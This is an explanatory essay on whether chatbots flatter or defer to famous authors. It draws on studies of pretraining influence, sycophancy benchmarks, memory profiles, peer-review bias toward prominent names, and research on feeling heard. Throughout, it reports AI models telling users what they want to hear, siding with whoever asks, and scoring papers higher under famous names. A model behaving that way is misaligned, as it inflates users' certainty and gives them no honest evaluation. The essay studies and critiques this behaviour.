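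The researchers also trained the model on random Chinese web pages, and on state-controlled news that covered the same topics and dates but did not follow a government script. Both made the model more favourable, but less so than the scripted articles did. So some of the effect came from training on Chinese text in general, and some from what was distinctive about the scripts. Waight and colleagues think consistent phrasing makes ideas easier for a model to learn. If so, an author who always calls free parking "a rent holiday for cars" might influence a model more than one who uses a new phrase each time.

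The essayist has written about 5,000 columns, which is not far short of the 6,400 articles in the experiment. But the researchers added those articles after the main pretraining, to a model that had seen relatively little Chinese. Her columns are in English and scattered among trillions of other tokens, many of which discuss the same subjects. Even the smallest amount of text the researchers tried had a strong effect, so the experiment doesn't show how little would be enough.

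Researchers could test this directly, probably for about the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues report. They could add one columnist's work to a corpus once, ten times or a hundred times, train a separate model on each version, give every model the same post-training, and ask about parking without mentioning her. They should also train a model on an equal amount of text by other people who share her opinion. If her columns had no more effect than that text, the model would have learned a popular view rather than hers in particular.

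Counting how often a name appears in training text would not be enough to predict a model's preferences. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested which news outlets models preferred, and counted how often each outlet appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining corpora. These counts did not explain the models' preferences, and several outlets with high counts ranked low. A frequently mentioned author might likewise have little influence on what a model recommends.

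Waight and colleagues also looked for signs of state influence in a large collection of Chinese web text. They found that 1.6% of documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, but the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread through other sites. Princeton's school of public affairs quotes Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, as saying that models "separate the message from the messenger" (Princeton SPIA, 2026).

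The researchers compared commercial models' answers about 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern with GPT-5.5. These comparisons are correlational, but their results are consistent with those of the pretraining experiment.

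Waight and colleagues expect a source to have most influence when it produces a great deal of text in a language that is rare in the corpus and mostly confined to one country. By this reasoning, even a world-famous columnist is unlikely to have much influence if she writes in English. A columnist who has written in Icelandic about parking for thirty years might supply a noticeable share of a model's Icelandic training text on the subject, and could have more effect on its default answers about parking in Icelandic.

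## Do models agree more when they know who is asking?

A chatbot that recognizes the essayist might answer her differently than it would answer a stranger, either because it has learned her opinions or because it defers to well-known people. But chatbots also flatter strangers, so her fame makes a difference only if the chatbot agrees with her more than it would with an unknown user who sent the same message.

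### How much agreement a stranger gets

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 people making economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. Across all the tasks, it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones.

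The researchers then sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their own chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and they found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. Sycophancy hasn't fallen steadily either. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

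Chatbots also take the user's side in personal quarrels. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum, each told from both sides. In one conflict, the first version comes from a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the second comes from the mother, who asks whether she was wrong to go. The forum had decided who was at fault, so a model that told each person they were not at fault was siding with whoever asked. DeepSeek did this in 43% of conflicts on its public website and 82.3% through its API, the interface for programmers.

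DeepSeek's result was unusual, because the public versions of the chatbots were generally more sycophantic than the API versions. The largest odds ratio was 7.56, which would raise a 20% rate of sycophancy to about 65%. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 earlier studies relied mainly on APIs, so those studies may underestimate how much chatbots flatter an author in an ordinary chat window.

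The baseline also depends on what researchers count as sycophancy. Klem and Peters point out that two established tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. Researchers who want to measure the effect of fame therefore can't use a baseline from another study and have to send the same messages to the same model on behalf of both famous and unknown people.

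### Thirty-eight students and their chats

Jain and colleagues tested whether models become more sycophantic as they learn about a user. They recruited American students to use a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, for whatever they would normally ask. The 38 students in the final analysis sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had several models answer new questions with and without these conversations.

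The researchers measured agreement sycophancy with ten quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, rewritten so that any student might plausibly have asked about them. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Some replies came from a model given a student's chats, and others from a model given an instruction to personalize its answers and a short memory profile made from those chats.

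| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's chats (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

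Memory profiles caused the largest increases, but the models may not have needed to know much about the students. Machine-written conversations about factual topics, which revealed nothing about any user, also raised agreement by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. In the two models where the researchers could check, a better understanding of a student's personality wasn't associated with more agreement. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize may have mattered more than the information about the user. An unknown person with a memory profile might therefore get as large an increase as a famous one.

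The results for perspective sycophancy were different. To test it, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten issues, such as immigration and taxes. For every issue, each student read two explanations, one written with the student's chats as context and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation was to their own views. The models also guessed each student's politics from the chats, and the student rated the guess.

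Having the chats made no significant difference on average, but students rated a model's explanations as closer to their own views when the model had guessed those views accurately. The researchers scored the guesses from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. For each additional point of accuracy, students' ratings were 0.20 higher for Claude and 0.12 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini.

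This second result matters more for the essayist because it depends on the model having information about a user's views, which her published work could provide. A model has to infer a student's politics from two weeks of questions about coursework and cooking, whereas a model trained on the essayist's columns could have learned her position on parking before she types anything about it. If models tilt their explanations towards a user's views when they have that information, they should do so more for a much-published author than for a stranger, at least on subjects she has written about. The increases in agreement sycophancy don't give a similar reason to expect models to treat her differently from a stranger.

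The effect and the study are both small, though. Each student rated only five pairs of explanations per model, for a total of about 190 pairs per model, and both models are now old. The same students judged both the guesses and the explanations, so someone who rates everything generously would give high marks to both, which could account for part of the link. The researchers also did not test memory profiles on the political questions.

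The ratings also show that an answer can seem close to a person's views even when the model has no information about that person. Without any context, GPT 4.1 Mini's explanations averaged 3.22 out of 4, where 3 meant "somewhat similar to my political views". An author who got the same explanations might easily think the chatbot had information about her.

### Profiles that match and profiles that don't

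In October 2026, Meta researchers published a much larger test with invented users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured "inappropriate agreement", in which a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. For example, a chatbot should not agree with the essayist if she says that no shop has ever lost a customer because of parking charges, but it can accept that she prefers trams to buses.

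The researchers wrote 3,298 test messages, each designed to get a model to agree with one of 953 invented people, and gave them to 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without any other information, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average, with rates from 0.2% to 48%. The researchers then put different kinds of text before the same messages, including long chats of about 32,000 tokens each.

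| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.35 |
| Long chat by the same person | +1.70 |
| Long chat by a very different person | +2.2 |
| Long chat about mathematics, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Matching profile, then the long technical chat | +2.42 |

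A matching profile made all 14 models more likely to agree inappropriately. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A mismatched profile had no clear effect (95% confidence interval −0.08 to +0.77). So the models became more agreeable only when the description of the user fit the person who seemed to be writing.

That looks like good evidence that models tailor their agreement to a particular user. But the researchers wrote each message for one of the invented people, so a matching profile could also increase agreement by making the message more believable. For example, a model might trust a dubious claim about hospitals more after reading that the user is a nurse.

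A personal chat by the wrong person raised agreement at least as much as one by the right person, while an equally long technical chat slightly reduced it, so the models were probably responding to personal conversation in general.

Bhattacharjee et al. and Jain et al. both found the largest increases in agreement with short profiles rather than long chats. A famous name could work like a very short profile, because it might lead the model to use much of what it has learned about the person. But the effect of a profile weakened when a long chat came between it and the test message. When Richard Dawkins talked to Claude for days, anything the model had learned about him from his books may have affected its replies less as the conversation grew.

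Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agreement is inappropriate in everyday use. All the people were synthetic, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the replies, including its own, though a check found no clear sign that it graded its own leniently.

### What human feedback rewards

One common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it when they rate chatbots' replies during post-training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this by comparing how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were in three collections of human ratings.

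| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters in all three had only a weak preference for agreement, and it was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

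Training could still strengthen a weak preference. In another experiment, the researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. These copies agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to favour the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, whereas randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

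The raters were mostly ordinary users and paid workers, so any habit of agreement that models learned from them should apply to everyone rather than favour celebrities. If models do give famous people special treatment, it more likely comes from what the models learned about those people, or about fame, in pretraining.

### Does it matter who makes a claim?

A model may agree with someone because it treats that person's opinion as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a statement supporting a wrong answer. The statement came from either the user, a neutral third party or an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work.

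The models followed the user's unsupported claim more often than the third party's, but they followed the credible source far more often than either. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. The models also deferred more to a source if the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for signs that the models were trying to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same influence in both cases. However, they also told the models in both cases that the score depended only on accuracy, which would have given the models less reason to please anyone. The test also covered factual questions, and the researchers found no consistent evidence that deference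 on facts and flattery about a user's work share a mechanism.

The models tested differed greatly in how often they adopted a user's suggestion. When half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted them 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. For suggestions from a reliable source, the figures were 27% and 98%. A chatbot that doesn't adopt the essayist's view may therefore be one that rarely changes its answer for anyone.

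These results suggest that a model could agree more with a recognized expert without flattering her. If it has learned that she has studied parking for thirty years, it may give her claims about parking more weight than a stranger's. That would be reasonable up to a point, but she could still mistake agreement based on her expertise for independent support.

Earlier studies disagree about whether expertise affects how often models agree with a wrong answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that seven small open models agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Users in the prompts described themselves as anything from beginners to professors, but this changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 points. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found nearly the opposite, that expertise did affect agreement, in 11 open models,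 but its prompts attributed the wrong answer to someone other than the user.

In one test, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of medical exam questions correctly without help. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when the prompt said that a first-year medical student favoured a wrong answer, and by 36 points when the prompt said that a board-certified physician did. The two studies used different models and questions, so the difference in results may not be due to who was speaking. But a model might well give little weight to credentials that users claim for themselves, and an author it recognizes wouldn't have to claim any.

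### Famous names on economics papers

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing fame itself. It gave four models 330 economics papers and asked whether a leading journal should publish them. Each paper appeared without an author, under the names of ten top-ranked economists, and under ten randomly generated names. The models scored each version from 1 (definite rejection) to 6 (acceptance without changes).

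GPT-4o mini scored papers about 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a top male economist than when they were anonymous. This was larger than the gap between its scores for papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also gave higher scores to papers with famous names, though all three models gave famous women a smaller advantage than famous men. Randomly generated names made no significant difference.

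Claude 3.5 Haiku did not clearly favour the famous economists, but like the other three models it gave higher scores to papers from MIT and Harvard. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that institutions had a similar effect outside economics. The study randomly varied the author identities on papers in the physical, biological and social sciences, and papers attributed to less prestigious institutions received lower quality scores in every field. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites further studies in which AI reviewers favoured prominent authors and elite institutions.

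In the economics experiment, the researchers varied names separately from institutions, so the three models must have learned in pretraining that the real names belonged to eminent people, or at least to economists. The randomly generated names belonged to nobody in the field, so comparing the two doesn't test whether the models favor eminent economists over obscure ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues included lesser-known economists in an earlier version of the study, and the models rated the prominent ones significantly higher.

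Models may have picked up this deference from people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which human reviewers assessed a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 65.4% of those who saw only the colleague's.

Authorship labels can also influence how models judge literary style. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), telling judges whether a person or an AI had written a passage shifted the preferences of 13 models by 34.3 percentage points and those of human judges by 13.7. The paper suggests that naming a human author may also have given the passage some literary authority. If so, models could praise a celebrated novelist's chapter more warmly when she uploads it under her own name than under an invented one.

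### Deference to fame and knowledge of views

A model that defers to fame should give a higher rating to anything the essayist submits, even an essay against parking charges that contradicts her published views. A model that tailors its answers to her views should favour parking charges even when she asks a neutral question. It might also tailor its answers to an unknown user who has explained her opinions. The economics experiment is evidence of deference to fame, because the models scored the quality of the papers, not whether they agreed with the authors. Jain and colleagues' political test is evidence of tailoring, because their students weren't famous.

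No one appears to have published an experiment measuring how much more a chatbot agrees with a user when it is told that the user is a particular famous person, or one testing whether a model agrees more with an author it recognizes only from her prose. The idea that models agree more with such an author is an inference from separate findings: some models can identify authors without any account data, models can often describe public figures' published positions accurately, and information about a user can make a model more agreeable.

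The inference could fail because Jain and colleagues and Meta both put the information about the user in the prompt, whereas a model that recognized the essayist would have to recall her views from training. Recent models also vary widely in how they respond to information about a user. GPT 5.1's agreement didn't change significantly when Jain and colleagues gave it chats or profiles, and Claude 4.6 Opus barely changed in Meta's test.

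Researchers could separate the two effects by asking a model the parking question on behalf of four people: the essayist, an equally famous opponent of parking charges, an invented person, and a second invented person whose message briefly summarises the essayist's views. If the model leaned towards charges for the essayist and against them for her opponent, it would be using what it had learned about their opinions. Comparing its answers for the essayist and the fourth person would show whether the essayist's name had any effect beyond her opinions. To measure deference, the researchers could submit the same essay under each name and compare the praise.

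An author would have trouble detecting such an effect from her own chats. If fame had the same average effect as a matching profile in Meta's test, it would produce one extra inappropriate agreement in about every 14 messages, even if all her messages were as tempting to agree with as the researchers' test messages. Yoshua Bengio's trick of attributing his ideas to a colleague wouldn't isolate the effect either.

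## Why people feel understood, and when the feeling misleads

An essayist can feel understood by a chatbot that has learned nothing from her columns. *Feeling heard*, a paper that defines the experience, notes that it depends on how the speaker perceives and interprets the listener's behaviour. The speaker has to perceive attention, empathy and respect, and a listener can appear to offer all three without having read her work. Experiments on people who aren't famous can therefore show how much of her experience can be explained without assuming the chatbot was trained on her writing.

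### Replies that made strangers feel heard

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked about 500 people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Some received a reply from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and others from another participant, whom the researchers had asked to make the recipient feel understood. The researchers varied the label independently of the real source, so some people read a chatbot's reply labeled as a person's, and others the reverse. In the end, 456 people rated the replies from 1 to 7.

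These averages come from a rerun of the analysis on the published data in a Korean university's statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Practice in experiments and statistical analysis").

| Rating | Chatbot's reply | Person's reply | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| The reply was accurate | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
| The responder understood me | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
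| Connection to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard, but labeling a reply as AI made them feel less heard, whoever had written it. Wakslak says in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". The label had a smaller effect on people who already liked AI.

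When a reply was labeled as coming from a machine, people's sense of connection fell by 0.93 points, but their rating of how accurately they had been understood fell by only 0.32. An author who says that a chatbot understands her could likewise mean that it follows her argument, that it cares about her, or both.

Later experiments mostly found the same effect of the label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes one that gave everyone AI-written replies and randomly labelled some as human. People found the replies labelled human more empathetic, but less so if they suspected the writer had used AI to edit them.

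In Wenger and colleagues' four studies, participants chose whether to hear from a person or an AI, and the replies were always labelled truthfully. In the first three, participants chose a person 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they felt more heard when they chose the AI. The difference was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduates had written the human replies, and 0.21 points when the writers were trained crisis responders and other people whose replies had been rated highly empathetic.

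Yin and colleagues' participants, by contrast, felt about equally heard by people and chatbots when replies were truthfully labeled. The newer study used GPT-4o, a better model than the one behind Bing Chat, which Yin and colleagues used. It also counted ratings of AI replies only from people who had just chosen an AI reply, and they may have been more receptive to it.

Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had, even though they knew which replies came from the AI. The more effort they perceived, the more heard they felt. This fits Mishra's argument that readers treat warmth as a sign of attention that takes effort, and suggests that they do so even when they know a machine is responding. Some ChatGPT users describe a similar experience. One man said in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, "It felt good, even though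 I wasn't talking to a human."

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People often accept a vague description as a precise account of themselves. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students a personality test and, a week later, a character sketch presented as their individual result. Every student got the same sketch, taken mostly from an astrology book. It described the reader, for instance, as tending to be self-critical and having a good deal of unused ability. On average, the students rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5.

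In Yin and colleagues' study, Bing Chat wrote each reply for one person, so the study did not repeat Forer's test, in which students read a sheet of paper. But many of Bing Chat's sentences would have suited anyone. It used the words "that sounds like a very", followed by an adjective such as "difficult" or "stressful", in eight of ten replies printed on the Korean course page, and in seven it told the person what they deserve. It told someone who couldn't decide whether to repair or replace a truck that "You have to weigh the costs, benefits, risks, and opportunities of each choice."

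The replies also repeated details the person had supplied, such as an uncooperative colleague or a partner's accident. A general statement next to a specific detail may seem more personal than either would alone. To measure how much the general statements contribute, researchers could remove the details from the replies and show each person a reply written for someone else.

The same problem affects attempts to measure whether a model has understood someone. In the first version of *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study of 38 students, models tried to infer each student's politics and personality from two weeks of chats. 58% of the students judged the models' understanding of their politics at least somewhat accurate, and 88% judged the understanding of their personality so. The models may have been better at inferring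 personality, but the students may also have accepted descriptions of their personality too easily, as Forer's students did. A student who opposes a tax, by contrast, knows whether the model got that right.

A chatbot might tell the essayist that she sees streets as the result of choices and is impatient with people who think streets had to turn out as they did. This would delight her, but it would fit nearly everyone who writes about cities. She could check whether the description is specific to her by asking for similar ones of four other urban columnists, removing the names and seeing whether she can pick out her own.

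### Familiar words and liking

People can also like a speaker more when the speaker repeats their words. In *Mimicry for Money* (2003), Rick van Baaren and colleagues had a waitress repeat some customers' orders word for word and acknowledge others with a phrase such as "coming up". The customers whose words she repeated left larger tips. Because she decided whom to imitate, the experiment shows that the repetition itself made a difference. She didn't need to understand anything about the customers beyond what they wanted to eat.

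For *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (2011), Molly Ireland and colleagues recorded 40 speed dates and measured a less obvious kind of similarity: how closely each pair matched in their use of small words such as "the" and "but". Pairs who matched more closely were more likely to want to see each other again. This result is correlational, and people may start to talk alike because they are getting on well.

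Neither study involved a chatbot. The nearest early test with a machine was a 2000 experiment by Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee, who had computer voices read book reviews aloud. Both extroverts and introverts tended to prefer a voice that sounded like their own personality type. The similarity was in manner rather than wording, and the voice did not respond to anything the listener said.

These findings make it plausible that an author would warm to a chatbot that used her framings. They also show that the chatbot wouldn't need to have learned those framings in pretraining, because it could repeat phrases from her last message, much as a waitress can repeat an order she has just heard.

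### When resemblance is unpleasant

People don't always like a chatbot that resembles them. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones, Griffioen and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intimacy*, which fine-tuned chatbots on individuals' own social media data. Many participants called the personalized chatbots creepy, invasive or uncanny. This fits poorly with the training explanation, because these chatbots had definitely learned from the participants' writing.

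One possible reason is that they knew where the resemblance came from. An author who doesn't notice her own phrases in a reply may just think it makes good sense, while one who recognizes them may feel that someone is trying to manipulate her. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of posts and comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, gives this idea some support. Some users had detected the chatbot's flattery by asking it about things they already knew, such as the quality of their own writing. One had proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and the chatbot praised them. Once users noticed the flattery, they often found it irritating.

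But people who notice this sometimes still enjoy it. Noshin and colleagues also found that isolated or traumatized users often sought affirmation deliberately. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which flattery from a computer pleased people who knew it was insincere. Dawkins, too, recognized his own expressions in Claudia's letters and enjoyed them.

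Where the words come from may matter more. Dawkins had given Claudia his phrases during their conversations, so getting them back was like sharing a joke with a friend. A chatbot that has learned from its user's old social media posts may repeat things the user wrote for other people or had forgotten. Columns fall between these two cases. The essayist published "rent holiday" hoping that others would use it, and would probably be glad to see it in a stranger's letter to the newspaper, but she might feel differently about a phrase from an email to her sister.

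An author may see a chatbot as an ally when it talks to her and shares her framing, but as a replacement when it imitates her voice. Nick Cave and Salman Rushdie both objected to imitations. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which agreement from a very friendly chatbot reduced trust because users found the combination inauthentic.

These explanations are guesses, since the experiments differ in too many ways to compare. Researchers could test them by giving columnists the same reply, containing one of their own framings. They would tell one group that the framing came from their published work, a second that it came from the current chat, and a third nothing about its source. If knowing the source makes resemblance unpleasant, the first group should like the reply less than the third. A version written in the columnist's own voice would show whether imitation makes columnists like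 the reply even less.

### What agreement does to people's certainty

Feeling understood does little harm if the author just enjoys the conversation, but it matters more if it makes her surer that she is right. The best evidence on this comes from three experiments with 2,405 Americans by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

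In the most realistic experiment, reported in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people each recalled a real conflict in their lives and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The agreeable version endorsed people's conduct about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

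People who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. They rated the agreeable version's answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects on certainty were larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points, perhaps because people are less invested in an imaginary quarrel and defer more readily to someone else's judgment. One of these experiments also compared warm replies with neutral ones. Agreement affected how right people felt in both styles, and the style itself made no significant difference.

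In the other study, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed author more when they thought it was a person, but agreement increased their certainty by about the same amount in both cases. People who remind themselves that they're talking to a chatbot may therefore be less protected from its influence than they think. Yin and colleagues found that an AI label made people feel less heard, so the label seems to reduce that feeling without reducing the effect of agreement on certainty.

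The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the critical version making people doubt themselves, though some of it must have. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The experiments also concerned quarrels, where people badly want to be in the right. An essayist asking about parking may want this less, though a longtime columnist may want it almost as much.

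The participants were ordinary people recruited online, so a flattering chatbot can make people more certain and more trusting even if it wasn't trained heavily on their writing. Fame could increase these effects.

### Two mistakes about a sympathetic reply

When a chatbot agrees with the essayist in her own vocabulary, she might wrongly infer from the wording that it has understood her argument. She might also mistake its agreement for independent evidence that she is right.

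To check for the first mistake, she can ask about a case where her phrase seems to fit but her argument doesn't apply. She could ask, for example, whether free parking outside a supermarket, on the supermarket's own land, is also "a rent holiday for cars". A chatbot that has only learned the phrase might say yes, but one that has learned the argument should point out that the public isn't giving away any land, since the supermarket bears the cost and probably recovers it from all its customers, including those who came on foot.

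The second mistake is about evidence. An adviser's agreement supports a claim only if the adviser is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the essayist thinks there is an even chance that parking charges help local shops. She asks an adviser who agrees with such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 40% of the time when they are false. If the adviser agrees, the probability becomes

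(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

An adviser who agrees 90% of the time, whether her claim is true or false, is more encouraging, but the agreement is no evidence that she is right, because the same calculation gives 50%. The table adds a third adviser, who usually flatters but is slightly more likely to agree with true claims.

| Adviser | Agrees if true | Agrees if false | Probability after agreement | Probability after disagreement |
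|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Mostly flattering | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Agrees regardless | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The essayist learns almost nothing when the mostly flattering adviser agrees with her, but she learns as much from its disagreement as from the discerning adviser's. If a chatbot that nearly always praises her says one of her claims is wrong, she should take that seriously.

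A chatbot can be like an adviser who agrees with you whether or not you are right, even if it isn't trying to please you. Suppose it tells a columnist that charges help shops. If it learned this from her columns, it would have said the same had she been wrong. If it learned the view from others in her circle, its agreement might be some evidence for a person who had never heard their opinion. But she has heard it many times and presumably took it into account when she formed her own, so the chatbot's agreement probably gives her little new evidence.

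Asking several chatbots helps only if their errors are unrelated. If three independent, discerning advisers all agreed, their agreement would raise a 50% probability to 89%. If all three had absorbed the same source, their agreement would count as one adviser's and raise it only to 67%. Because developers sometimes train models on other models' output, the true figure probably lies between the two.

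Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have made this second mistake. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", about as often as those who talked to the critical one did. In the experiment that measured how objective people thought the adviser was, agreement had a stronger effect on those who thought it was objective.

An author can make either mistake without the other. A model might understand her argument completely and still be useless as a second opinion, because everything it learned about the subject came from her. Another might misread her column but have learned from good independent evidence that her conclusion is correct.

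### When the feeling is right

The feeling of being understood may also be accurate. A model that has learned the essayist's arguments might apply them correctly to a new case, work out their implications and raise the objections a careful reader would. Many of her human readers also learned her arguments by reading her, so dismissing this as mere repetition would mean dismissing their understanding too.

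In Yin and colleagues' experiment, participants rated how strongly they felt six emotions in their situation, from happiness to disgust, before anyone replied. The responders then guessed those ratings. For one participant, Bing Chat was exactly right about two emotions, one point off on three and two points off on the last, for an average error of 0.83 points. Overall, it guessed more accurately than the human responders. Guessing similar ratings for everyone might have worked fairly well, since most people describing a difficult situation are sad and worried, but the human responders could have done that too. The chatbot may therefore have made people feel more heard partly because it read their emotions more accurately.

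Some critics would reply that none of this is real understanding. Wenger and colleagues describe a dispute in which some people consider AI empathy fake, and perhaps deceptive, because a machine has no feelings to share, while others care whether the recipient benefits. This dispute is more about caring than comprehension. A chatbot could know why the essayist would exempt hospitals from parking charges without caring about her.

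If a model could accurately predict a public figure's unpublished views, that would be good evidence that it understands her. To test this, she could write down her answers to 20 yes-or-no questions that she has never discussed in public, then have someone else ask the model what she thinks, in a new chat that contains none of her answers. A model could do well just by guessing what her allies usually think, so its score should be compared with the score from that method. If guessing from her allies' views gets 14 right and the model gets 18, the model has probably learned something about her in particular, since a guesser with a 70% chance of being right on each question would score 18 or more only about once in 28 attempts. A close friend's score would show how well someone who knows her can predict her answers.

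Criticism that she accepts would be another sign of understanding, and harder to explain as flattery. The objection should be new to her and depend on what she argued. The objection that parking charges hurt the poor applies to anyone who supports them, and she might accept it as readily as Forer's students accepted their sketch. She could guard against this by asking the chatbot to criticize her latest draft and another columnist's draft on the same subject, then having a colleague mix the objections. If she can tell which ones were meant for her, and an economist agrees that they expose a real weakness, the chatbot has understood at least that draft.

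Neither test shows where the understanding came from. A model might predict her views because it was trained on her columns, or criticize her draft well because the draft was in front of it. Of the named authors in these studies, Dennett came closest to reporting that a model had predicted his views. He said a few of its best answers contained something he would endorse, but researchers had fine-tuned that model on his work. To find out whether pretraining is enough, the essayist and a little-known writer who shares her politics would both have to try the prediction test with an ordinary chatbot.
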